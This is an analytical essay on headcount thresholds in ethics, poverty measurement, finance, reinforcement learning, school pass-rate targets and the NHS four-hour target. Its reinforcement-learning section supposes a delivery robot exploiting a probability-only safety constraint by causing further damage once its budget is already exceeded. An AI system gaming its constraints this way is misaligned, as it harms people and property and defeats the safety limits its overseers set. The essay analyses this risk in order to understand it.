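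The reply seems fair, but the argument before it is less secure. A sufficientarian could hold that falling short of the threshold is bad in itself. The unit that takes someone from 99 to 100 then matters because it removes the last of her shortfall, just as every earlier unit removed some of it, and reaching the threshold adds no further value. Benbaji's position is close to this, since he thinks reducing the number of people who are badly off is only derivatively important. The disagreement is over whether reaching the threshold has value of its own, and Timmer's premise comes close to assuming that it does.

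He mentions another version, in which the distribution below the threshold comes first and the headcount only breaks ties. This version avoids Shields's case completely, but the number of people with enough would then seldom make a difference.

### Doubts about arguing from numbers

The philosopher Lasse Nielsen is suspicious of numerical counterexamples to sufficientarianism. He thinks they are persuasive because numbers such as 99 and 100 look close together. Sufficientarians care about values such as autonomy, capability or contentment, and Nielsen calls numbers "empty" if they do not stand for anything meaningful in those terms. He adds that many such values are satiable, meaning that a person can have all there is to have of them. Some may be binary, so that a person either has them or does not. Nielsen mainly targets other objections, including the complaint that sufficientarian judgements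 change too abruptly at the threshold, but his doubt also applies to Shields's case.

Knight, who also uses a threshold of 100, gives several reasons why such numbers are legitimate. People at 99 and 100 have similar amounts of benefit, and a sufficientarian who sees a great moral difference between them should be ready to defend it. Sufficientarians, including Frankfurt, use numbers themselves. The numbers are also only a convenience, because the same cases work without them as long as people can fall slightly or far short of the threshold.

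Suppose that enough mobility means being able to get through an ordinary day without help. One person can do everything except fasten her shoes. Another is paralysed from the neck down, and treatment would restore all his movement except the fine control needed to fasten shoes. A clinic can treat only one of them. A headcount sufficientarian has to choose the first person, because only she would reach the threshold, and this choice seems no better than it does in examples that use numbers.

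Nielsen could answer that independence is binary, so the man who regains nearly all his movement still lacks it. But he would be much better off, and a theory that gives this improvement no weight leaves out something that matters. The answer amounts to Frankfurt's claim about worthless increments, and it holds only where partial progress is worthless.

Satiability is a weaker property and gives the headcount even less support. Cato and Chung point out that a person's autonomy might rise steadily with their resources until it is complete, and then stay level. Autonomy would then be satiable, but each step up would have mattered as much as the last. Satiability could explain why benefits above the threshold stop counting, but headcounters also need a reason to ignore benefits below it. Nielsen concludes that philosophers should remain sceptical of numerical counterexamples, but does not claim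 to have proved sufficientarianism correct.

### Accepting the upward transfers

One can also accept the objection's conclusion and argue that the alternatives are as bad, as Zameska does in a 2021 commentary on the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's book *Setting Health-Care Priorities*. Zameska proposes a "revised lexical" view, on which reducing the number of people below the threshold always comes first, reducing their total shortfall comes second, and benefits above the threshold come last.

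Zameska's view answers Benbaji's complaint about indifference because, unlike the plain headcount, it is sensitive to how badly off people are. With a threshold of 10, two people at −10 have a total shortfall of 40, while two people at −100 and −1,000 have a total shortfall of 1,120. A plain headcount treats the two pairs as equal, but on Zameska's view the second is clearly worse.

The revised view does not answer Shields or Arneson, as Zameska accepts. When the population size is fixed, it still gives priority to the number of people who have enough. It therefore implies that three people at 11, −1,001 and −1,002 are better off as a group than three people at 9, because two are below the threshold instead of three.

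Zameska replies that the same absolute priority avoids a different bad result, illustrated by an example from Benbaji. A deadly disease will kill 100,000 young people in two days. Doctors have enough money either to cure one of them, who will then live a normal life, or to give all 100,000 one very pleasant day. The pleasant days add up, by stipulation, to more welfare than the cure. Prioritarians must then choose the pleasant days, and so must sufficientarians who add up weighted benefits below the threshold. Shortening the day to a minute and increasing the number of patients makes the result more absurd.

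Zameska finds this at least as hard to accept as the upward transfers, and suspects that people's reactions will depend on their other moral views. Since every theory has some unwelcome consequences in extreme cases, the sensible choice is the theory with the fewest.

But the revised view gets Benbaji's case right only because the cure takes somebody over the threshold. If the cure instead gave the patient a long life slightly below the threshold, nobody would cross it, and the view would fall back on total shortfall. It would then favour the 100,000 pleasant days, even though the patient would lose almost as much without the cure as in the original case.

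The pleasant days seem the wrong choice because one person loses a whole life so that each of the others can have a single day. The upward transfers seem wrong for a similar reason, since one person forgoes 98 units so that another can gain one. A rule under which small gains could not outweigh a very large one would give the intuitive answer in both cases without a welfare threshold. Such a rule has well-known difficulties, especially in deciding how large a gain must be before smaller ones stop counting against it. Even so, avoiding Benbaji's case does not require accepting Shields's.

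Zameska also appeals to population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. Many theories imply the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion extremely happy ones. The revised view avoids this if lives barely worth living are below the threshold, because adding people below the threshold always makes things worse. But a view that put minimizing total shortfall first, and further welfare second, would avoid it too, because every person added below the threshold increases the total shortfall. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is therefore no reason to put the number of crossings ahead of everything else.

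### Which axiom the objector rejects

The arguments so far have all relied on judgements about cases. Economists have also asked which general principles imply the headcount. Anyone who rejects the headcount must also reject at least one of those principles.

Someone who wants to minimize total shortfall can accept all but one of the four properties from which Alcantud and colleagues derive the headcount. The exception is that raising a person to the top of the scale in the better of two distributions can never make it the worse one, even if that person also rises in the other. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and compare a pair of people at 0.5 and 0 with a pair at 0 and 0.4. The total shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.6, so the first pair is better. Now raise the first person to 1 in the better pair and to 0.99 in the other. The shortfalls become 0.5 and 0.1, and the order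 reverses. An objector would think it should reverse, because the first person is now doing very well in both pairs and the comparison should depend on whether the second person is at 0 or at 0.4. Rawls's fuller version of maximin gives the same reversal if the first pair starts at 0.5 and 0.1 and the second at 0 and 0.4.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount differently. They rank allocations of consumption goods, such as food and clean water, without assuming a threshold in advance. Three of their conditions are familiar. First, the ranking must compare every pair of allocations and contain no cycles. Second, it must not depend on which person gets which share. Third, people who have the same share in both allocations must not affect how the two are ranked, a condition called separability.

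Chambers and Ye call their new condition sufficientarian judgment. It says that if everyone starts with the same share and a change to Alice's makes society worse off, no change to Bob's share can then make things better. For instance, if 0 for Alice and 5 for Bob is worse than 5 each, then 0 for Alice and 7 for Bob cannot be better than 0 and 5. Chambers and Ye present this as absolute priority for the worst off, because nothing done for Bob can make up for even part of Alice's loss.

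In outline, the proof assumes that there are three grades of share, good, middling and poor, and that moving anyone up a grade makes society better. Everyone starts with a middling share, and then Alice drops to a poor one, which makes things worse. Sufficientarians judge that moving Bob up to a good share is no improvement while Alice has a poor one. But separability requires that the value of moving Bob up not depend on how Alice is doing, so by the first assumption it must be an improvement. This contradiction means there can be at most two grades. Since it does not matter who is in which, only the number of people in the higher grade can matter.

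So a condition meant to protect the worst off, combined with separability, leads to a view on which it doesn't matter how badly off they are. Chambers and Ye also describe a version in which having enough means having at least a fixed amount of every good. In that version, a person who is slightly short of clean water but has plenty of everything else counts the same as a person with nothing.

Which condition the objector should reject depends on the view they hold instead. Prioritarians, and people who want to minimize total shortfall, can keep separability and reject sufficientarian judgment, because they think a gain to Bob has some value even when Alice is worse off. A supporter of plain maximin can keep sufficientarian judgment but must reject separability, since on that view a gain to Bob matters only if nobody is below him. Rawls's fuller version keeps separability and satisfies a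 weaker condition that Chambers and Ye also study, under which a gain to Bob can improve matters but never fully make up for Alice's loss. An objector who keeps separability therefore has to accept that benefits to the better off count for something even while others are badly off.

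## What changes when outcomes are uncertain and deadlines are short

Bourguignon and Fields's policymaker knew exactly what each payment would do. Most people who hand out help, such as tutors and doctors, know only that it improves someone's chances. The natural way to extend the headcount score to such cases is to use the expected headcount, which adds up each person's probability of being at or above the threshold. Three people with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an expected headcount of 1.5.

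To maximize this sum, a helper has to spend each hour where it most raises someone's chance of having enough. Suppose an hour of help would raise one person's chance from 0.9 to 1.0 and another's from 0.2 to 0.7. The first person is closer to having enough, but the second takes priority because their chance rises five times as much. The order would reverse only if the second person's gain took more than five hours of help.

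### Who gains the most probability

This example uses the same five people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, with the threshold at 10, and adds a sixth at 11. Each person's level now changes by a random amount before anyone checks it, and these changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The table shows how many percentage points one unit of help adds to each person's chance of ending at 10 or above.

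| Starting level | Small swings (standard deviation 2) | Large swings (standard deviation 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 15.0 | 7.6 |

A unit of help changes whether someone reaches the threshold of 10 only if luck would otherwise leave them less than one unit short. With small swings in luck, this almost never happens to someone who starts far below the threshold, so a unit raises the chance of having enough about 170 times as much for the person at 9 as for the person at 3. With large swings, it raises that chance only a little over twice as much. The person at 11 already has enough but might fall below the threshold, and a unit given to them to prevent that adds as much to the expected headcount as a unit given to the person at 8.

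Other kinds of uncertainty can favour the poor. In *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020) model families who face costs at random times, such as medical bills. A family is ruined if its savings ever drop below zero. If a family starts with no savings, its probability of ruin is the average monthly total of these costs divided by its monthly income after regular expenses, provided that this income is larger than the average total.

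Suppose one family has an income of 10 and average shocks of 9, so its probability of ruin is 0.9. Another has an income of 2 and average shocks of 1, so its probability of ruin is 0.5. An extra unit of monthly income would lower the first probability to about 0.82 and the second to about 0.33. A planner who wants as few ruined families as possible would help the second family first, while one who wants to protect the most vulnerable family would help the first. Abebe and colleagues prove that ranking families by income, by probability of ruin, or by how much a subsidy reduces the expected number ruined can produce exactly opposite orders.

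If all the families face the same shocks, though, the three rankings agree, and the poorest family comes first under an expected headcount too. The exception is a family whose income does not cover its average shocks, which is certain to be ruined in the long run unless a subsidy raises its income above them. A family with an income of 1 and average shocks of 3 needs more than 2 extra units before its chances improve, so a planner with less than that to spend has no reason to help it.

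Employment services face a similar choice when they are judged by how many people find work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to sort job seekers into three groups: those with a high chance of finding a job within half a year, those with a poor outlook for the next two years, and those in between. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Austrian policy offered the most support to the middle group. This would maximize the expected number of people in work if support makes the most difference to that group. But predicting a person's chance of finding work doesn't by itself show how much that chance would rise with support.

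### Gambling with people below the threshold

The expected headcount also affects how much risk to take on someone's behalf. Suppose a person at 3 can either move to 5 for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-five chance of ending at 10 and a four-in-five chance of ending at 0. Only the gamble gives them a chance of having enough, so it has the higher expected headcount, even though its average result of 2 is worse than both the certain 5 and the 3 they already have.

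The gamble scores higher because being at 5 instead of 0 adds nothing to the score. Ligon and Schechter (2003), in *Measuring Vulnerability*, note that a policymaker could reduce the expected number of poor people by exposing poor households to as much risk as possible. They think this is the wrong way to treat risk. A very poor household with no chance of starving might not want to trade places with one that consumes more on average but faces greater risk.

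Even fair bets, which leave a person's average level unchanged, can raise the score considerably. If levels cannot fall below zero, a person at 3 can use fair bets to get at most a 0.3 chance of reaching 10, by staking everything on ending at either 10 or 0. If all five people below the threshold did this, the expected headcount would rise from zero to 2.7 without any spending.

A budget of 7 would then add 0.7 to the expected headcount whoever received it, as long as nobody got more than they needed to reach 10. Fair bets therefore remove the preference for the people nearest the threshold. They also raise the expected headcount to 3.4, more than the three people nearest-first allocation lifts for certain. But an average of 1.6 people end up with nothing, and the expected sum of squared shortfalls is 160, compared with 130 under nearest-first allocation and 61.5 under poorest-first.

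The exponent *a* in the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke measures determines both who should get the money and whether gambling helps. With *a* below 1, fair bets among the poor can reduce expected poverty. With *a* at 1, they make no difference if nobody ends up above the threshold, and with *a* above 1, they increase expected poverty.

Calvo and Dercon (2007) argue in *Vulnerability to Poverty* that a measure of vulnerability should reflect both how likely poverty is and how severe it would be. One of their axioms requires vulnerability to rise with risk. They take a person's level as a fraction of the threshold, capped at one, raise it to a power between 0 and 1, and subtract the average across possible outcomes from one. With a power of one half, the person's vulnerability is 0.45 if they stay at 3, 0.29 if they move to 5, and 0.8 if they take the gamble.

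Calvo and Dercon point out that their measure equals the probability of being poor only if every poor person has nothing. That condition is close to Frankfurt's survival case, in which the gamble would clearly be right.

### Scoring dates and longer horizons

A headcount has to be taken on some date. Suppose help can raise a person by at most one unit a month, and the count is four months away. The people at 1 and 3 cannot reach the threshold of 10 by then, whatever the budget, so a helper who cares only about that count has no reason to start helping either of them. A school's test date can have the same effect.

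Repeated short periods can make the neglect permanent. Suppose a helper can provide one unit of help each month, and there is a count every four months. In the first period the helper lifts the people at 9 and 8 to the threshold, and in the second the person at 6. Only the two worst-off people remain, and neither can reach the threshold within one period, so a helper who never looks beyond the next count would stop helping. If the only count came after 23 months, the same helper could lift all five, in any order.

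Outcomes also vary more over longer periods. If independent shocks of the same size arrive every month, the spread of outcomes grows with the square root of time, so the large swings in the table correspond to a period about six times as long as the small swings do. Over the longer period, people far below the threshold have a better chance of crossing it, and help makes more difference to them. But extending the deadline doesn't remove a shortage of money. If there are only 7 units to spend and no uncertainty, nearest-first allocation still gives the highest count, however distant the deadline.

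Wu and colleagues compare short and long horizons in a model where a planner helps a fixed number of people at each step. People who get help gain welfare, and everyone else loses some. Worse-off people gain less from help and lose more without it. One planner always helps the worst off, while another helps those who benefit most at that moment, who tend to be the best off.

Under certain conditions, helping the worst off makes average welfare grow faster in the long run. The main one is that the help must outweigh the losses of everyone who goes without, even when gains are smallest and losses largest. The planner who helps the worst off then gradually brings everyone up to levels where losses are small, while the other planner ends up helping the same few people forever as everyone else's welfare declines. In simulations that started from incomes in a US household survey, helping the worst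 off did worse for the first few hundred steps and better after that.

The comparison concerns average welfare, but the proofs also imply that the first planner eventually lifts everyone above any given threshold, while the second lifts only as many people as can get help in a single step. A headcount taken late enough would therefore favour helping the worst off. Wu and colleagues find that the result for average welfare reverses if help cannot keep up with losses.

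A long horizon can also favour triage. Ikegami, Carter and colleagues (2018), in *Poverty Traps and the Social Protection Paradox*, simulated 300 households in an economy modelled on northern Kenya, where a household whose assets fall below a critical level tends to slide into lasting poverty. The simulated aid agency had an annual budget of 2.5 percent of initial national income, too little to lift all the poor out of poverty.

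One policy gave the largest transfers to the poorest. The other, which Ikegami and colleagues call triage, first helped households that a shock had just pushed below the critical level, starting with those closest to it. It then helped others it could lift past that level, and gave any remaining money to the neediest. For the first eight to ten years, the average poverty shortfall was smaller when the poorest got the most. After that it was smaller under triage, because fewer households had fallen into poverty and more of the budget was left for people who would always need support.

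The simulation assumes that the agency knows each household's ability, assets and shocks, which Ikegami and colleagues admit is implausible. The threshold in their model is also unusual, because crossing it changes whether a household goes on to build up assets or lose them. Preventing a small fall now therefore greatly reduces the help needed later. A poverty line or pass mark need not have this effect, and if it doesn't, triage around it may bring no later gain to the people passed over.

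### Value-at-risk and the worst states of the market

Finance has a version of this problem in which an investor spreads wealth over possible states of the market instead of over people. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio has a given probability of exceeding over a given period. If the one-year value-at-risk at 5 percent is $1 million, the portfolio has a 5 percent chance of losing more than $1 million in that year, but the figure doesn't measure how much more. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in those worst cases. Value-at-risk was the dominant measure in financial regulation for decades, though some newer rules, including the Basel III banking standards, use expected shortfall, according to *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020).

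*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor who maximizes expected utility but must limit the probability of ending with wealth below a floor. The investor can insure against any state of the market, but insurance against a crash costs the most because a payout is most valuable when everyone is poor. Basak and Shapiro proved that the investor therefore insures against moderately bad states, so that wealth in those states ends exactly at the floor, and leaves the worst states uninsured, up to the full probability that the limit allows.

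Suppose the investor will have 120 in a good market, 80 in a poor one and 50 in a crash, and the poor market and the crash each have a 5 percent probability. The investor is allowed a 5 percent probability of ending below a floor of 90, so insuring against one of the two bad states is enough. The poor market needs a payout of 10 and the crash needs a more expensive payout of 40, so the investor insures only against the poor market. Paying for this insurance reduces wealth in the other states, leaving the investor with less than 50 in a crash.

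The result resembles nearest-first allocation because moderately bad states are raised exactly to the floor while the worst are left far below it. It also resembles the harsher version of the objection from the worst off, since the worst states lose wealth to pay for improving less bad ones. Basak and Shapiro show that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it.

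When it is still unclear whether wealth will end above the floor, Basak and Shapiro's investor may also gamble by holding more stocks than an unconstrained investor would, hoping that a rising market will bring wealth up to the floor. As the final date approaches, this departure grows larger but occurs in a narrower range of market conditions. They also cite a 1999 example by Browne in which the way to maximize the chance of reaching a target by a fixed date is to buy a binary option, which pays either a set amount or nothing.

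One proposed remedy is to limit the present value of losses below the floor instead of their probability. The investor then partly insures against the worst states and ends up with more wealth in them than an unconstrained investor would have.

A limit on severity may fail if the investor likes risk. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* identifies an equivalence between limits on Value-at-Risk and limits on expected shortfall when the investor's objective is not concave, meaning that the investor is not risk-averse at some levels of wealth. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) considers investors who are cautious about gains but seek risk when facing losses. In typical idealized markets, limits on expected shortfall don't reduce the utility such an investor can achieve, though even weak limits based on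 a risk-averse utility function can. Someone rewarded for the expected headcount also has reason to seek risk below the threshold, so a cap on average losses in the worst cases might not stop them from gambling.

### Limits on failure in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers often add constraints to make the resulting behaviour safer, and some of these limit only the probability of failure. The method in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) maximizes expected reward while keeping the probability of breaking a safety budget below a set limit. It estimates this probability by recording whether each trial run broke the budget, so a run that slightly exceeds the budget counts the same as one that far exceeds it.

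The constraint has this gap by design, but that does not show that trained systems exploit it. Basak and Shapiro's reasoning suggests when they might. Suppose a delivery robot may exceed its damage budget on one run in a hundred. Once it has exceeded the budget on a run, further damage on that run does not affect the constraint. If driving carefully takes time and reduces the reward, slowing down then gains the robot nothing unless the reward itself penalizes damage.

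*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also aims to limit the probability that total cost exceeds a set amount. It reports that when violations are very rare, estimates based on counting them become unreliable, as do estimates of conditional value-at-risk. Its alternative is named after Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance to bound the chance of an extreme value. Because a rare but enormous cost increases the variance, such a bound can discourage severe failures even when the stated goal concerns only their probability.

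Other researchers limit the severity of harm directly. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk by the likelihood and magnitude of harm, and limits the average harm in the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for investment portfolios and for robots in uncertain environments.

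This approach works only if the recorded costs reflect severity. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) bases the constraint on speed itself in tasks that involve speed, but in navigation tasks it assigns a cost of one for a violation and zero otherwise. With these zero-or-one costs, the average over the worst tenth of cases is ten times the probability of a violation, up to a maximum of one. Limiting that average therefore only limits the probability of a violation, so a light scrape counts the same as a serious crash.

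## Schools and hospitals scored on a threshold

A helper who wants as many people as possible above the threshold will often pass over those far below it. Much of the evidence on whether real helpers do this comes from schools with pass-rate targets and hospitals with waiting-time targets. Some of it concerns intent, some effort and some outcomes, and evidence of one doesn't establish the others. Managers may plan to concentrate on people near the threshold without changing what their staff do. Staff may shift their effort without leaving anyone worse off. People far below the threshold may do badly for reasons unrelated to the score.

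### The pass-rate rule in No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required American states to test pupils in reading and maths from third to eighth grade, roughly ages eight to fourteen. Each state chose the score that counted as "proficient" and set a schedule of target pass rates that had to reach 100 percent by 2014. A school met its target if enough of its pupils passed, both overall and in each large enough subgroup, such as a racial group or pupils in special education. A school that fell short could still be counted as meeting the target if its pass rate had risen substantially. Schools that kept failing had to offer pupils transfers and extra services, and eventually risked forced reorganization.

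A pass rate is a headcount score. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach 2007) models how a school scored this way would divide extra teaching among its pupils. In the model, a test score is the sum of a pupil's ability, the extra teaching they get, and luck. Every hour of extra teaching costs the same, and the school's penalty rises with the number of pupils who fail. The school's best plan may give no extra teaching to the strongest or weakest pupils. The strongest will probably pass anyway, and the teaching the weakest would need costs more than an extra pass is worth to the school.

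The model predicts a cut-off below which pupils get no extra help, much like the critical level in Bourguignon and Fields's budget problem. Among the pupils who do get help, the weakest get the most, because the school teaches each of them until they all have the same chance of passing. The model therefore doesn't predict that teachers will spend most of their time on pupils who are one mark short.

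Raising the pass mark can leave more weak pupils too far below it for the school to think extra help worthwhile. It also causes more pupils to fail, which makes each extra pass more valuable to the school, so weak pupils could get more help or less. Strong pupils can only benefit, since fewer of them are certain to pass without help. When the federal Department of Education was encouraging states to set high standards, Neal and Schanzenbach warned that these could hurt the disadvantaged children No Child Left Behind was supposed to help.

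The law's 100 percent proficiency target gave schools little reason to help pupils who were far behind, though its defenders could argue that it left no pupil to ignore. The target was more than a decade away, and most pupils would have left their schools by then. An eighth-grader who reads at a fifth-grade level, for example, is unlikely to become proficient within a year and will usually be at another school the year after.

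### Chicago before and after

Until 2001, the Illinois state test had few consequences for Chicago's schools. In 2002 it became the test that decided whether they faced federal sanctions. Neal and Schanzenbach compared the fifth-graders who took it that spring with those who took it a year earlier. Both groups had also taken the state test in third grade, when little depended on it. Neal and Schanzenbach used the earlier group to predict fifth-grade scores from third-grade scores. They then checked whether pupils in the later group scored above or below these predictions in each of ten bands of third-grade achievement, with about 2,000 pupils a year in each band.

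Pupils from the third band to the ninth did better than expected in both subjects. The largest gains were in the sixth band, at just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and a little over 0.13 in maths. The two lowest bands showed no gains. Three of their four estimates were negative, but the only statistically significant one was a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations in maths in the lowest band. So pupils in these bands mostly missed out on gains that others made, and there is only weak evidence that they did worse than expected.

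The bands that made no gains were also the least likely to pass. Judging by the earlier group's results, pupils in the bottom two bands had less than a 10 percent chance of reaching either standard. Pupils in the fifth band had just over a 20 percent chance in maths and just under a 35 percent chance in reading.

The second comparison uses a reform that Chicago began in 1996. The city put schools on probation mainly according to how many pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also told pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade that they would have to attend summer school, and possibly repeat the year, if they scored below a separate, much lower mark. Fifth-graders faced no such mark, so their results mostly reflect the pressure on schools. Neal and Schanzenbach compared pupils who took the same form of the test in 1996 and 1998.

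| Pupils | Pass marks with consequences | Weakest pupils | Pupils who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade, 2002 | State standard, for the school | No gain in the bottom two bands | Sixth band, by up to about 0.13 standard deviations |
| Fifth grade, 1998 | National norm, for the school | No gain, or a slight loss | Middle bands, by about a month of learning in reading |
| Sixth grade, 1998 | National norm for the school, and a lower mark for the pupil | Some sign of a gain in the bottom band | Third and fourth bands, by over two months |

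With the lower mark in place, the gains were larger in every band and reached weaker pupils. Pupils in the bottom band had almost a 20 percent chance of clearing the lower mark in each subject, so this is what one would expect if help goes to people with a realistic chance of crossing a threshold. But the lower mark also gave pupils a strong reason to work, and their effort may explain some or all of the difference. Even with the lower mark, gains were close to zero for the weakest 5 percent in an earlier analysis that used twenty narrower bands.

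Neal and Schanzenbach found the same pattern in the 2002 results when they compared pupils only within the same school and when they grouped pupils in other ways. The pattern did not appear between 2004 and 2005, when both groups of fifth-graders had been under the federal law since third grade. They could not test for a similar earlier trend, because the state test had existed for only three years before 2002.

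The Chicago data also don't directly measure what teachers did, so inferring their effort from pupils' outcomes depends on the model. Neal and Schanzenbach acknowledge that schools might have adopted a curriculum that suited average pupils better than weak ones, which would produce the same results without any teacher deciding to neglect anyone.

### What teachers said they were doing

Fieldwork provides some of the missing evidence on intent and effort. Jennifer Booher-Jennings (2005) studied a Texas elementary school where teachers used earlier test results to sort pupils into groups. According to Neal and Schanzenbach's summary of the study, the teachers then concentrated on pupils who could reach the state standard with moderate extra instruction. White and Rosenbaum (2007) found a Chicago school that aimed a new after-school programme at pupils near important cut-offs. The term "educational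 triage" comes from Gillborn and Youdell (2000), who saw English schools select pupils for special teaching to get more of them above the threshold.

In 2007, a staff member at a school in Rockville, Maryland, told the *Washington Post*, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The principal had also told staff to cross off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and to focus on the rest.

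These accounts establish that some schools knowingly practised threshold triage, but they come from too few schools to show how common it was or how much the other pupils lost. Two larger studies provide some evidence about those losses. Reback (2006) found that under the Texas system of the 1990s, scores rose most among pupils whose improvement would add most to their school's pass rate. Burgess and colleagues (2005) found that less able pupils in England made less progress in schools where many of their classmates were close to an important threshold. Competition for teachers' attention would explain this, since borderline pupils would take up more of it in schools that had many of them.

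Schools can also raise pass rates by keeping weak pupils out of the test, which requires no change in teaching.

### Studies that found gains at the bottom

The largest study of the question, Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer's *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017), found mostly evidence against triage in more than two million test records from several states. While the federal law was coming into force, states had some choice over which grades would count towards a school's target, so Ballou and Springer could compare maths results in the same grade before and after it began to count. If schools were practising triage, pupils near the pass mark should have pulled ahead of weaker ones once their grade counted. Instead, low achievers mostly made the larger gains. Signs of losses among the strongest pupils were inconsistent.

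With this design, a change that affected all grades at once, such as a new reading programme, is less likely to be mistaken for the effect of the pass-rate rule than in the Chicago comparison, because the federal law was already in force throughout. But a school may already have been preparing pupils in a grade that didn't count yet, because they would soon be in one that did. The comparison would then leave out some of the school's response.

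Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen reached a similar conclusion about North Carolina in *Status versus Growth* (2010). They followed pupils over ten years to see what happened after a school missed its target and came under more pressure to improve. Pupils below the pass mark made gains in these schools, more clearly in maths than in reading, and there was little or no sign that schools neglected those far below it. Under the pass-rate rule, higher-performing pupils did worse in reading, and their total losses were larger than the gains among lower-performing pupils. This kind of neglect would also be expected under a headcount score, since the higher-performing pupils were already likely to pass.

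The fieldwork alone does not justify dismissing the two findings. A teacher in Texas may have crossed pupils off a list while teachers in North Carolina helped similar pupils, and large samples are a much better guide to the usual effect than a few schools that attracted attention.

### How the height of the standard changes the result

Jennifer Jennings, who did the Texas fieldwork under the name Booher-Jennings, studied pupils in a large urban school district with Heeju Sohn in *Measure for Measure* (2014). They found that schools under pressure did favour the pupils closest to proficiency. When the standard was easy, these were lower achievers, who gained most, so inequality in scores fell, but when it was hard, higher achievers gained most and inequality rose.

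With the threshold at 10, a budget of 7 for the five people at 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 goes to the three best off. With the threshold at 4, only the people at 1 and 3 are below it, so the same headcount rule helps the two worst off, which takes 4 units. Gains among low achievers are therefore not necessarily evidence against threshold triage, because they could result from triage around a low threshold.

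Jennings and Sohn also compared results on the test used to judge schools with results on a second test of similar skills that had no consequences for the schools. The effects on inequality appeared only on the first test. They concluded that teachers had coached pupils near the pass mark in skills specific to that test. If so, the pupils who were passed over missed some coaching but perhaps not much teaching in reading or maths, and a gap in official scores may overstate how far behind they fell. Studies using different tests can therefore disagree about the same schools.

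Chicago may differ from the other places partly because its bottom fifth of pupils had almost no chance of passing, whereas a broad category such as "pupils below the standard" includes many who could pass with a little help. Time probably mattered too, because Chicago's schools learned only months before the 2002 test how much would depend on it, which was too late to bring a very weak pupil up to the standard. Ballou and Springer studied the following years, when schools could plan further ahead and knew that their targets would keep rising.

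A more generous explanation is that many teachers had always wanted to help their weakest pupils, and outside pressure got them the time and money to do it. Test scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this from triage around an easy standard. It would help to know whether the weakest pupils still received help where they had no realistic chance of passing. In Chicago, such pupils did not gain, but that is one city, and the result rests mainly on two groups of fifth-graders.

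The school studies support the claim that schools under pressure tend to favour pupils who can plausibly reach the standard, and that this excludes the weakest pupils when the standard is far above them. They don't support the more general claim that pass rates leave the weakest pupils behind.

### England's four-hour target

The National Health Service in England aims to admit, transfer or discharge 95 percent of patients within four hours of their arrival at an accident and emergency department. Performance is scored by the share of patients who meet this limit, so a patient who leaves after four hours and five minutes counts as a breach just as one who leaves after thirty hours does.

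The four-hour target is harsher than a school's pass mark in one respect, because a patient who has waited longer than that can never meet it, whereas a pupil who fails this year may pass next year. After four hours, treating the patient sooner can improve the hospital's score only by freeing a bed or cubicle, which reduces delays for everyone else.

The patients who are easiest to see on time are usually not the sickest. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 66 percent of visits end with the patient going home and 15 percent with admission. A patient who needs admission has to wait for a free bed on a suitable ward, and the A&E department does not control when one becomes available. Departments for minor injuries and illnesses meet the target for about 96 percent or more of their patients. Major departments, which treat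 the most serious cases, met it for 60.9 percent in the financial year 2025–26.

A lower target can weaken a hospital's reason to attend to the hardest cases. If 15 percent of visits end in admission, a hospital with a 95 percent target must find beds within four hours for at least two-thirds of the patients it admits, even if everyone else leaves on time. The health service last reached 95 percent over a full year in 2013–14, and since 2023 it has had lower interim targets. The target for March 2026 was 78 percent, which a hospital could reach with every admitted patient over the limit, as long as about 92 percent of the others left on time. These calculations use the national mix of visits, but major departments admit a larger proportion of their patients.

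Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle make the same complaint about the lower targets in *Capital Incentive Schemes* (2025), a paper for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents emergency doctors. They say such targets encourage hospitals to look for quick wins, while patients who will miss the four-hour mark anyway may wait more than twelve hours.

### The plan for "near miss" breaches

In December 2025, A&E departments dealt with 73.8 percent of patients within four hours, against a target of 78 percent by March. NHS England's *Integrated Performance Report* (2026), prepared for its February board meeting, announced "significant further action" to close the gap. The plan was to increase national communications and target "clear areas of improvement opportunity", such as patients who do not need admission, children, and "near miss" breaches. The report does not define a near miss,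 but the phrase presumably refers to patients who only just exceed four hours. The stated purpose was to improve performance within the month and prepare for a new model of emergency department.

In the trade publication *Health Service Journal*, Ian Higginson, the president of the Royal College, objected to this nearest-first allocation (HSJ, 2026). He asked how a focus on near misses would help an elderly patient facing a wait of twelve hours or more for a bed. He agreed that patients who can go home should be treated as quickly as possible, but said that they are not the people who come to most harm.

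The plan only partly establishes intent. NHS England proposed to concentrate effort near the threshold, but not to withhold it from patients facing much longer waits, as threshold triage would. In the same report, NHS England separately aimed to reduce waits of over twelve hours from 10.5 percent of visits to below 10 percent. It planned to do this by reducing delays inside hospitals, sending some patients to other services, and giving extra support to hospitals struggling with long waits.

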